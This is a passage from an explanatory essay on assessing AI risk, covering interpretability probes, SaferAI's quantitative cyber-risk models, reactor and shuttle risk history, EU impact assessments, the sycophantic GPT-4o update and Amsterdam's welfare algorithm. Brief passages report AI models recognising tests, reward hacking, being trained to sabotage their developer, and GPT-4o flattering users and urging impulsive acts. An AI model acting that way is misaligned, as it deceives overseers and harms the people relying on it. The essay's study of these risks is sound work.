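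An assessor could report the score with the activity intact and with it suppressed, to show how much the score depends on the model recognizing the test. Neither result would be the true rate in use. Interfering with activations can damage other abilities, which may cause misbehavior that has nothing to do with tests. A fair experiment would also suppress unrelated activity of similar strength and check that this does not have the same effect.

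Interpretability teams have become more practical over the past year or so. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses problems where it can check progress against experiments. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model does not write about and tracing the causes of incidents. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers are still some way from fully understanding how these networks work, so a probe that finds nothing can't yet prove that a model has no hidden objective.

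Results for particular faults are more encouraging. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that need little enough compute to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study which found that pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotages only rarely would be a harder test.

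### The same weights in different hands

Better methods would make these measurements more accurate, but any measurement of a model's weights would still give the same result for identical copies, however they are used. For example, a tutor can use a model to explain fractions to 20 children, while a criminal group uses an identical copy to send two million messages that appear to come from a school and ask parents to pay an overdue fee. If 1 recipient in 20,000 pays £1,000, the group takes £100,000 from 100 families.

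The argument can be put more formally. The impact depends on the weights and on how people use them, while the measurement depends on the weights alone:

impact = f(weights, use)
measurement = g(weights)

If two uses of the same weights have different impacts, no formula can calculate the impact from g alone. Even a complete account of every neuron would leave out the number of messages and the recipients' bank balances. Legal limits based on the computing power used in training have the same problem.

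Probes read activity during use, and this activity does differ between the tutor and the criminals. That is a good reason for a company that runs a model on its own servers to monitor it there. But a group that has downloaded the weights can leave the monitor out. The request may also look harmless. For example, the criminals could ask for a polite reminder about a school fee and add their own account number afterwards. The parents would lose their money, but a probe for knowing falsehoods would correctly detect none, because the model stated nothing that it represents internally as false.

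Even a perfect lie detector would not catch honest mistakes. When GOV.UK Chat gave wrong guidance on who could claim tax-free childcare, there may have been no sign inside the model that the answer was wrong, and a lie detector would not have helped a family that missed a payment as a result.

Like low benchmark scores, measurements of the weights can still help to rule out a danger if they show that a model lacks the knowledge it would need. But the finding would apply only to the weights measured, and a user could supply the missing knowledge by training the model further or connecting it to a library of laboratory manuals.

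## Can the expected harm be calculated directly?

A measurement of a model's weights leaves out what people do with the model. Quantitative risk models are meant to include this, and they give an estimate of harm that a decision-maker can compare with the cost of a safeguard. The £65,000 estimate for the benefits chatbot was a very crude example. SaferAI, a research organisation, has published a much more developed method and tried it on cyberattacks.

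### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. For deliberate misuse, it multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack 10 small firms a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. Now suppose AI attracts 20% more groups, lets each group make 20% more attacks, raises the success rate from 5% to 7%, and increases the cost of each success by 10%. The expected harm more than doubles, to about $111 million a year, even though none of these invented changes is dramatic.

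The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allowed 560 combinations, so they kept a small number that were plausible, mostly had precedents and seemed likely to change with AI. Second, they break each scenario into the four factors and divide the probability of success into the stages an attack must pass through. Third, they estimate every factor for a world without AI, as a baseline. Fourth, they choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually benchmark scores. Fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given score. Finally, a computer combines the estimates into a range of possible totals.

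The estimates for a world without AI come from past incidents and published statistics, and an outside expert reviews them. SaferAI tested this review by sending one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one expert and one scenario, and a reviewer who catches a plainly wrong figure may still be drawn towards a slightly wrong one.

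### Asking experts and simulating the total

No records show how a benchmark score affects the number of ransomware gangs, so the modellers have to ask experts. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for doing this without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the answer. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's main principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion.

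SaferAI uses a variant in which experts make their estimates alone, discuss the differences as a group, and then revise their estimates alone. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

In a typical question, the expert imagines an AI system that can reliably solve a certain benchmark task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to this system could develop a particular piece of malware. Each expert repeats this for about five levels of difficulty, so a scenario with ten factors needs 50 sets of estimates from each person in each round. The whole process can take up to a month of part-time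 work.

The computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random values to get a range of outcomes. It fits a curve to each expert's estimate of each factor, draws one value from each curve and multiplies them. In the invented example, one draw might give 150 groups, 12 attempts each, a 3% success rate and $400,000 in damage per success, or $21.6 million in total. The next might give 260 groups, 9 attempts, 8% and $900,000, or about $168 million. After many draws, the modellers can report the average, the range that contains the middle half of the totals, or the chance that losses exceed $1 billion.

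The simulation calculates what the experts' beliefs together imply. Running it for longer smooths the curve but can't correct a mistaken belief about how many gangs there are.

### The cyber results

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by a leading state. It used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to find.

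The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and asking it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

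In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could complete every benchmark task. In some scenarios, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made them more successful or more damaging.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, where the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts reasoned that existing AI tools would hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers. Small reductions have a large combined effect when factors are multiplied. For example, cutting each of four factors by 10% cuts the total by 34%.

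Murray and colleagues also suspect a statistical cause, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. The method calculates the average of a quantity such as damage from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the damage without AI is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is about $4.1 million. A simulated expert then says that with AI the most likely damage is $1.2 million, with a range from $0.8 million to $2 million. The expert thinks a typical attack has become worse, but the average falls to about $1.3 million because the drop in the maximum outweighs the increases in the other two figures.

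Human experts and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for small firms, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Total risk is calculated by multiplying four factors, three of which are quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The actual gap in total risk was more than tenfold in some cases.

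The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently having overlooked the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and this matters more if models become able to recognise what the estimates are for.

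Murray and colleagues offer the exact numbers as illustrations and advise against using them for decisions. The count of seven out of nine is also uncertain, because simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the scenarios. Two assumptions push the estimates up, namely that attackers can get round every safeguard and that defences do not improve. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum would leave out a good deal of harm.

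### Benchmarks that models have overtaken

The study treated a system that completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench as the best AI available. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed every task in a test that used 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. The study's hypothetical system therefore existed within months, at least on Cybench. A perfect Cybench score doesn't show how well a model would do on BountyBench, whose tasks come from real software.

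Once several AI models reach the top of a benchmark, a risk model that relies on it has to treat them as equally dangerous, even though they may not be. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks.

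Rapid change makes such a risk model hard to keep current. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models significantly exceeded that trend. Testers are building harder and more realistic tests, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

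Neither benchmark measures social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access or money. The experts had to use a model's skill at hacking puzzles to guess how well it could write a convincing email. So phishing, the scenario with the largest increase, is also one of the scenarios the benchmarks fit worst. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the approach's main limitation. It plans to add evidence from realistic simulated networks, transcripts and incident records.

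### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has ten stages, and an attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is

0.8^10 = 0.107, or about 11%

But if one cause decides the outcome of every stage, such as whether the attacker has a working AI tool, the stages all succeed or all fail. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 80%, more than seven times higher, although each stage's chance of success is still 80%.

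Most real cases lie somewhere between. If half the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 95% of the time, and the other half pass it 65% of the time, the average for each stage is still 80%. About 60% of skilled attackers complete all ten stages, compared with about 1% of the others, so the overall success rate is 31%. A modeller who multiplied the averages would report 11% and understate the harm almost threefold.

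SaferAI deals with part of this problem by asking experts how likely an attacker is to pass each stage, given success at the one before. In the example, the correct answers would start at 80% for the first stage, rise to 83% for the second and reach 94% for the tenth, because by then nearly all the remaining attackers are skilled. Multiplying those answers gives the right total of 31%. But this adjustment is hard to make by intuition, and an expert who keeps answering 80% reintroduces the error.

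Dependence also affects the uncertainty in the total. Suppose each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty then grows with the square root of the number of factors, so four factors give twice the uncertainty of one, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 3², or 9. If all four errors are in the same direction, the factor is 3⁴, or 81.

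| Best estimate of $100 million a year | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (factor of 9) | $11 million | $900 million |
| All errors in the same direction (factor of 81) | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion |

The errors are quite likely to be in the same direction. An expert who underestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably underestimate its effect on all four factors. SaferAI partly accounts for this by drawing all the values in each simulated total from the same expert, so one person's high guesses stay together. This does not help if the whole group makes the same mistake. The method also leaves out some real connections between the factors. For example, more criminals will probably try an attack once it succeeds more often.

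Most current AI risk models assume that their factors are independent, according to Jackson and colleagues, who consider this assumption rarely justified. Modelling every connection would be a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Each connection also needs its own estimate, which may be so uncertain that including it doesn't improve the result.

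### Nuclear reactors and the space shuttle

Engineers have faced these difficulties before. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to electrical cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled several safety systems at once. Anyone who had assumed that those systems would fail independently would have thought this combination of failures almost impossible.

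Later that year, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study used event trees, which start from a fault and branch according to whether each safety system works, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or about once every 200 years across 100 reactors.

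A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study in 1978. The group thought the method was a real advance and wanted regulators to use it more, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

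Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study's estimate of the overall probability was doubtful, but its ranking of the causes would have helped regulators decide where to look.

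Without a careful calculation, estimates of the same risk can differ widely. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In an appendix to its report, he noted that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one.

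By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Because the managers gave a number, the flight record could be used to show that it was badly wrong. A claim that the shuttle was "very safe" would have been much harder to disprove.

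### Why AI is harder to model

Reactors and shuttles consist of parts with known functions. An engineer can look up how often a type of pump fails, and the ways it can fail stay the same. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern AI models do not divide into such parts and may discover ways of pursuing a goal that their designers never considered. They compare assessing these models to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Unlike the weather or metal fatigue, criminals also change their methods in response to defences.

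Historical data is also limited. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations, so even the success rate of ordinary cybercrime is uncertain. It will become harder to estimate what would happen without AI as criminals start to use AI routinely and old records go out of date.

The worst events may have no comparable precedent. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. To count as catastrophic, the attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Estimating its probability therefore requires reasoning about how grids work, since past frequencies help very little.

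*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied the six-step structure to biological weapons and found too little evidence to support a numerical limit. That conclusion seems right, given how much uncertainty remained after the largest laboratory trial of novices. The steps can still help researchers decide what to study next, even if they don't produce a final number.

SaferAI's method also handles extreme losses poorly. Its ranges describe how unsure experts are about the average harm, and people find it hard to allow for a rare attack that does a thousand times the usual damage. Murray and colleagues therefore expect the total to be too low where such attacks are possible, and recommend modelling them separately.

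### Alternatives to a single precise estimate

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for less precise estimates, placing the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The likelihood is the probability that the capability exists, multiplied by the probability that someone would misuse it if it exists and the probability that such misuse would cause harm. For example, probabilities of about 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 would give a likelihood of about 1 in 10,000.

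Bands suit the evidence better than a figure like $111 million, and assessors can use them for harms with no history. But a safeguard that halves a risk may leave it in the same band, which makes the improvement hard to see. Bands can also reintroduce the problems of risk matrices, because two risks in the same probability and severity bands could differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. Even a wide band may be too narrow, since the shuttle estimates covered three orders of magnitude.

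Bayesian networks address dependence more directly. They are diagrams in which each circle represents something uncertain and arrows show what influences what. In the ten-stage attack, a circle for the attacker's skill would have an arrow to every stage. The network would then give the correct 31%, and it could also be updated with evidence. If an attacker had passed the first five stages, the probability that this attacker was skilled would rise from 50% to 87%, and the estimated chance of passing the remaining stages would also rise.

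SaferAI's risk models are simple networks of this kind. Jackson and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal that includes defences as well as attacks and calculates the probability of crossing a set limit on harm. However, the number of estimates needed grows rapidly as more causes are added. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modelling a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

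A harm that nobody has thought of will be missing from any network. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The teams would repeat the process to move more events out of the unimagined group.

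Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An insurer can use details like these to work out which insured buildings would be contaminated, but could calculate little if asked only to consider "radiological terrorism".

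Carpenter and colleagues expect that detail will restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a full account exposes steps that make no sense. But detail could also have the opposite effect, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters may reduce this bias, but it won't show how many disasters are still missing from the list.

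Some critics would skip the modelling and ask experts directly about the final outcome. A commenter on SaferAI's post suggested that this would probably give better answers than asking about each step. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does something similar on a large scale, asking 272 experts to estimate how severe the harm from each of a range of AI risks would be over five years. Murray and colleagues concede that an expert who judges a whole attack can draw on knowledge of how such attacks usually turn out, while experts who judge separate steps may each be picturing a different attack. But a direct estimate doesn't show which step a defender should block, or why two experts disagree.

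### The case for explicit numbers

The modellers' main reply to their critics is that published numbers make disagreements specific. Two experts may both call a ransomware risk "high", but their estimates might show that one expects twice as many gangs while the other expects the same gangs to demand larger ransoms. Checking the first prediction would require evidence about recruitment, and checking the second would require evidence about payments. Police would also respond differently to each.

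A numerical prediction is also much easier to test than a prediction that harm will increase "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent records show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data once AI can complete all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for security firms to notice.

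Insurance claims offer an early but weak check. According to Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), 85.3% of the cyber insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 came from someone believing a fraudulent message, voice or request, up from 17.7% two years earlier. This rise fits the finding that phishing would increase most. The insurer recorded no losses from attacks specific to AI, such as tricking a company's AI model with hidden instructions. However, the figures cover only one insurer's customers, they don't show how often the fraudsters used AI, and the share could have risen because other losses fell.

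For now, the relative results are probably more useful than the totals. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that safety engineers use probability estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to a risk, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. If the totals differ tenfold but every model ranks the same safeguard first, a company has a fair reason to start with that safeguard. The agreement is weaker evidence if all the models relied on the same experts or benchmarks.

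SaferAI hopes to run a stronger test by publishing predictions before a controlled study of people attempting cyber tasks with and without AI. The study would use a single AI system and test everyone at the same time, so changes in criminals' behaviour or companies' defences would not affect the comparison. It could check the estimated probabilities of success, but would provide little evidence about the number of criminals or the damage they do.

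## What does a broader assessment examine, and does it find what scores miss?

SaferAI's cyber models estimate victims' financial losses from deliberate attacks. The modellers do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms, such as a gradual loss of skill across a profession. An impact assessment, which is a structured inquiry into whom a system will affect and how, might cover them. It usually combines numbers with testimony and judgement, and it can cover harms that no formula includes, but it can also be slow, vague or easy to ignore.

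### What scores usually leave out

Suppose a city uses an AI system to choose which benefit applications to investigate for fraud, and the system wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 applicants in a year, or 2%. That figure would be the same whether the 200 were a cross-section of applicants or 150 of them were single mothers.

It also doesn't show whether the city can undo the harm. If an investigation delays a payment by a week, the city can pay the money later, but that won't give a family back a home it lost in the meantime. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government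 resigned over the affair in 2021.

People's rights can be affected even when they lose no money. An investigator may read an applicant's bank statements, visit their home, find nothing wrong and approve the claim. The applicant gets the full amount, but the city has still intruded on someone who did nothing to deserve it.

Other effects build up slowly. After ten years with the system, few caseworkers may know how to judge an application without it, and the city may have stopped replacing those who retire. Neither change would be visible in a single application. Researchers have developed few measures for such effects. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, 205 concerned harm to society as a whole, and all of these dealt with loss of information or damage to the environment rather than socio-economic, cultural or political harm.

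Many systems can also do more harm together than their separate scores suggest. Imagine ten employers whose screening software wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is

0.3^10 = 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If all ten employers use the same program and it judges each application the same way, the chance is 30%. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate in both cases. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international AI safety conference, makes the related point that insurers' methods work well for risks with a clear financial cost but can miss risks that come from several causes interacting.

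Finally, a risk score rarely counts benefits that people never receive. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its AI systems, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. A fraud system's error rate can't measure what the city gave up by spending money on fraud detection rather than on finding these people.

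Some scores include a few of these effects, and Canada's questionnaire includes questions about rights and reversibility. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more systematic approach in 2023, in which evaluators examine AI at three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society and institutions. For a benefits chatbot, an evaluator would test whether the answers are correct, observe what claimants do after reading them, and find out whether the telephone helpline closes and who loses access to advice as a result. The layers are hard to connect. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to later harm to users.

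### How an assessment proceeds

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives organisations guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and societies, including when to do it and what to record. A typical assessment has several steps, illustrated here with an invented example of a housing association that wants to use AI to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency.

The assessors first establish the system's purpose and context, including who ranks the requests now and whether the association hopes to speed up repairs or employ fewer people. They then list everyone the system could affect, including people who will never use it, such as tenants who report faults by telephone and the family living below a leaking flat.

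Next, they consult those people. Tenants might explain that they stopped reporting damp years ago because nobody came. The association's records would then understate the damp, and a model trained on them would learn to treat it as unimportant. The model would still score well when tested against the same records, so probably only someone who talked to the tenants would discover the mistake.

Expert testers then look for faults. They might describe the same gas leak in fluent English, in broken English and in an angry message, and compare the rankings. A field trial could follow on one estate, with a staff member checking every ranking before anyone acts on it. Song and colleagues compare such trials to the testing of new drugs, which starts with small, controlled studies and expands gradually so that researchers can find side effects.

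After the launch, the association monitors how long different groups of tenants wait. It also needs a way for a tenant or a plumber to report an incident, such as a dangerous fault that the system ranked low. Each finding should lead to a revision, a decision to stop, or a written reason for doing neither.

ARIA, a programme that the US standards institute NIST announced in 2024, combines several of these steps. It tests the same application with scripted questions (model testing), with people who try to make it fail (red-teaming), and with people who use it much as they normally would (field testing). In one pilot task, the application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting confidential information. If an application withheld the plot in model testing but revealed it to ordinary users, the evaluators would know that the scripted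 questions had missed a weakness.

### What European law will require

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out an impact assessment on fundamental rights before they first use an AI system. In most of the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, the requirement applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

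The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A 2026 law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for the listed high-risk systems, as CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* explains. The Commission published a draft questionnaire in November 2026 and will take comments on it until 15 January 2027.

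The law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, lists six requirements. An organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, taking into account what the developer has disclosed. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then send the completed questionnaire to a national authority and update the information if something changes.

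Article 27 covers purpose, context and affected people reasonably well. But it does not require a field trial or an account of the benefits, and it sets no level of risk at which an organisation must abandon its plans.

The article doesn't prescribe a way of rating the risks either. A May 2026 note by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero proposes one for researchers who apply for EU funding. The note comes from the Commission's research directorate but is not official guidance, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). An assessor places each right on a four-step scale from low to very high. The level depends on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of repairing the damage. The assessor does not convert these levels to numbers or average them.

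An insurance tool's very high risk to equal treatment therefore stays visible even if the tool poses little risk to other rights. But each risk level combines likelihood and severity, so the method has some of the same weaknesses as a risk matrix.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

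OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about health and suicide. It then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version. The results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new model.

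OpenAI's own experts had also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for either. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against good numbers, and it released the update.

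The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please people would be expected to get good ratings.

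Monitoring after release worked better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the trial with users looked good. In some cases, volunteers will try a model before its release. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Starting an assessment with who used the product, and for what, might have raised the issue before anyone designed a test.

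The GPT-4o case is good evidence that experienced testers can notice problems the metrics miss, but it is a single case, and it became known because it went wrong. OpenAI does not report how often testers had doubts about an update that later proved harmless. If there were nine such false alarms for every real problem they noticed, stopping whenever a tester had doubts would delay nine good updates to prevent one bad one. That might still be worthwhile, but one case isn't enough to tell. The account is also OpenAI's own, and it does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice.

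### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing an AI system called Smart Check to choose the cases instead. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

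The city took great care. It chose a type of model whose results people can explain, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, also lists separate assessments of data protection and human rights.

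The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. The council's comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age, but did not change the basic plan. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

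In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the model was biased against migrants and men. How large the bias was, and even its direction, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
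| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This was reasonable, but the city could not have calculated which measure to equalise, because when the true rate of problems differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

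To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the rest, it did the reverse. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the adjustment had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

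In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. That November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot.

The model made the extra flags because more than half of the cases in its training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 26% of the applications that don't need investigation. Out of 1,000 applications, it makes 130 wrongful flags if half need investigation, but 242 if only 7% do. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged someone.

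The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. With more wrongful flags in each group, the same ratio would be stronger evidence of a real difference. Whether or not chance played a part, the city could not be confident that the model treated people fairly.

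The pilot was also a form of measurement, since it counted flags and errors, but it found what the earlier scores had missed because it measured the system in real use. The Participation Council asked whether the city should profile applicants at all, which could not be settled by measuring error rates. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved the project. He may be right, but an objection to profiling in principle isn't supposed to depend on how well the model works.

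### Weaknesses of impact assessments

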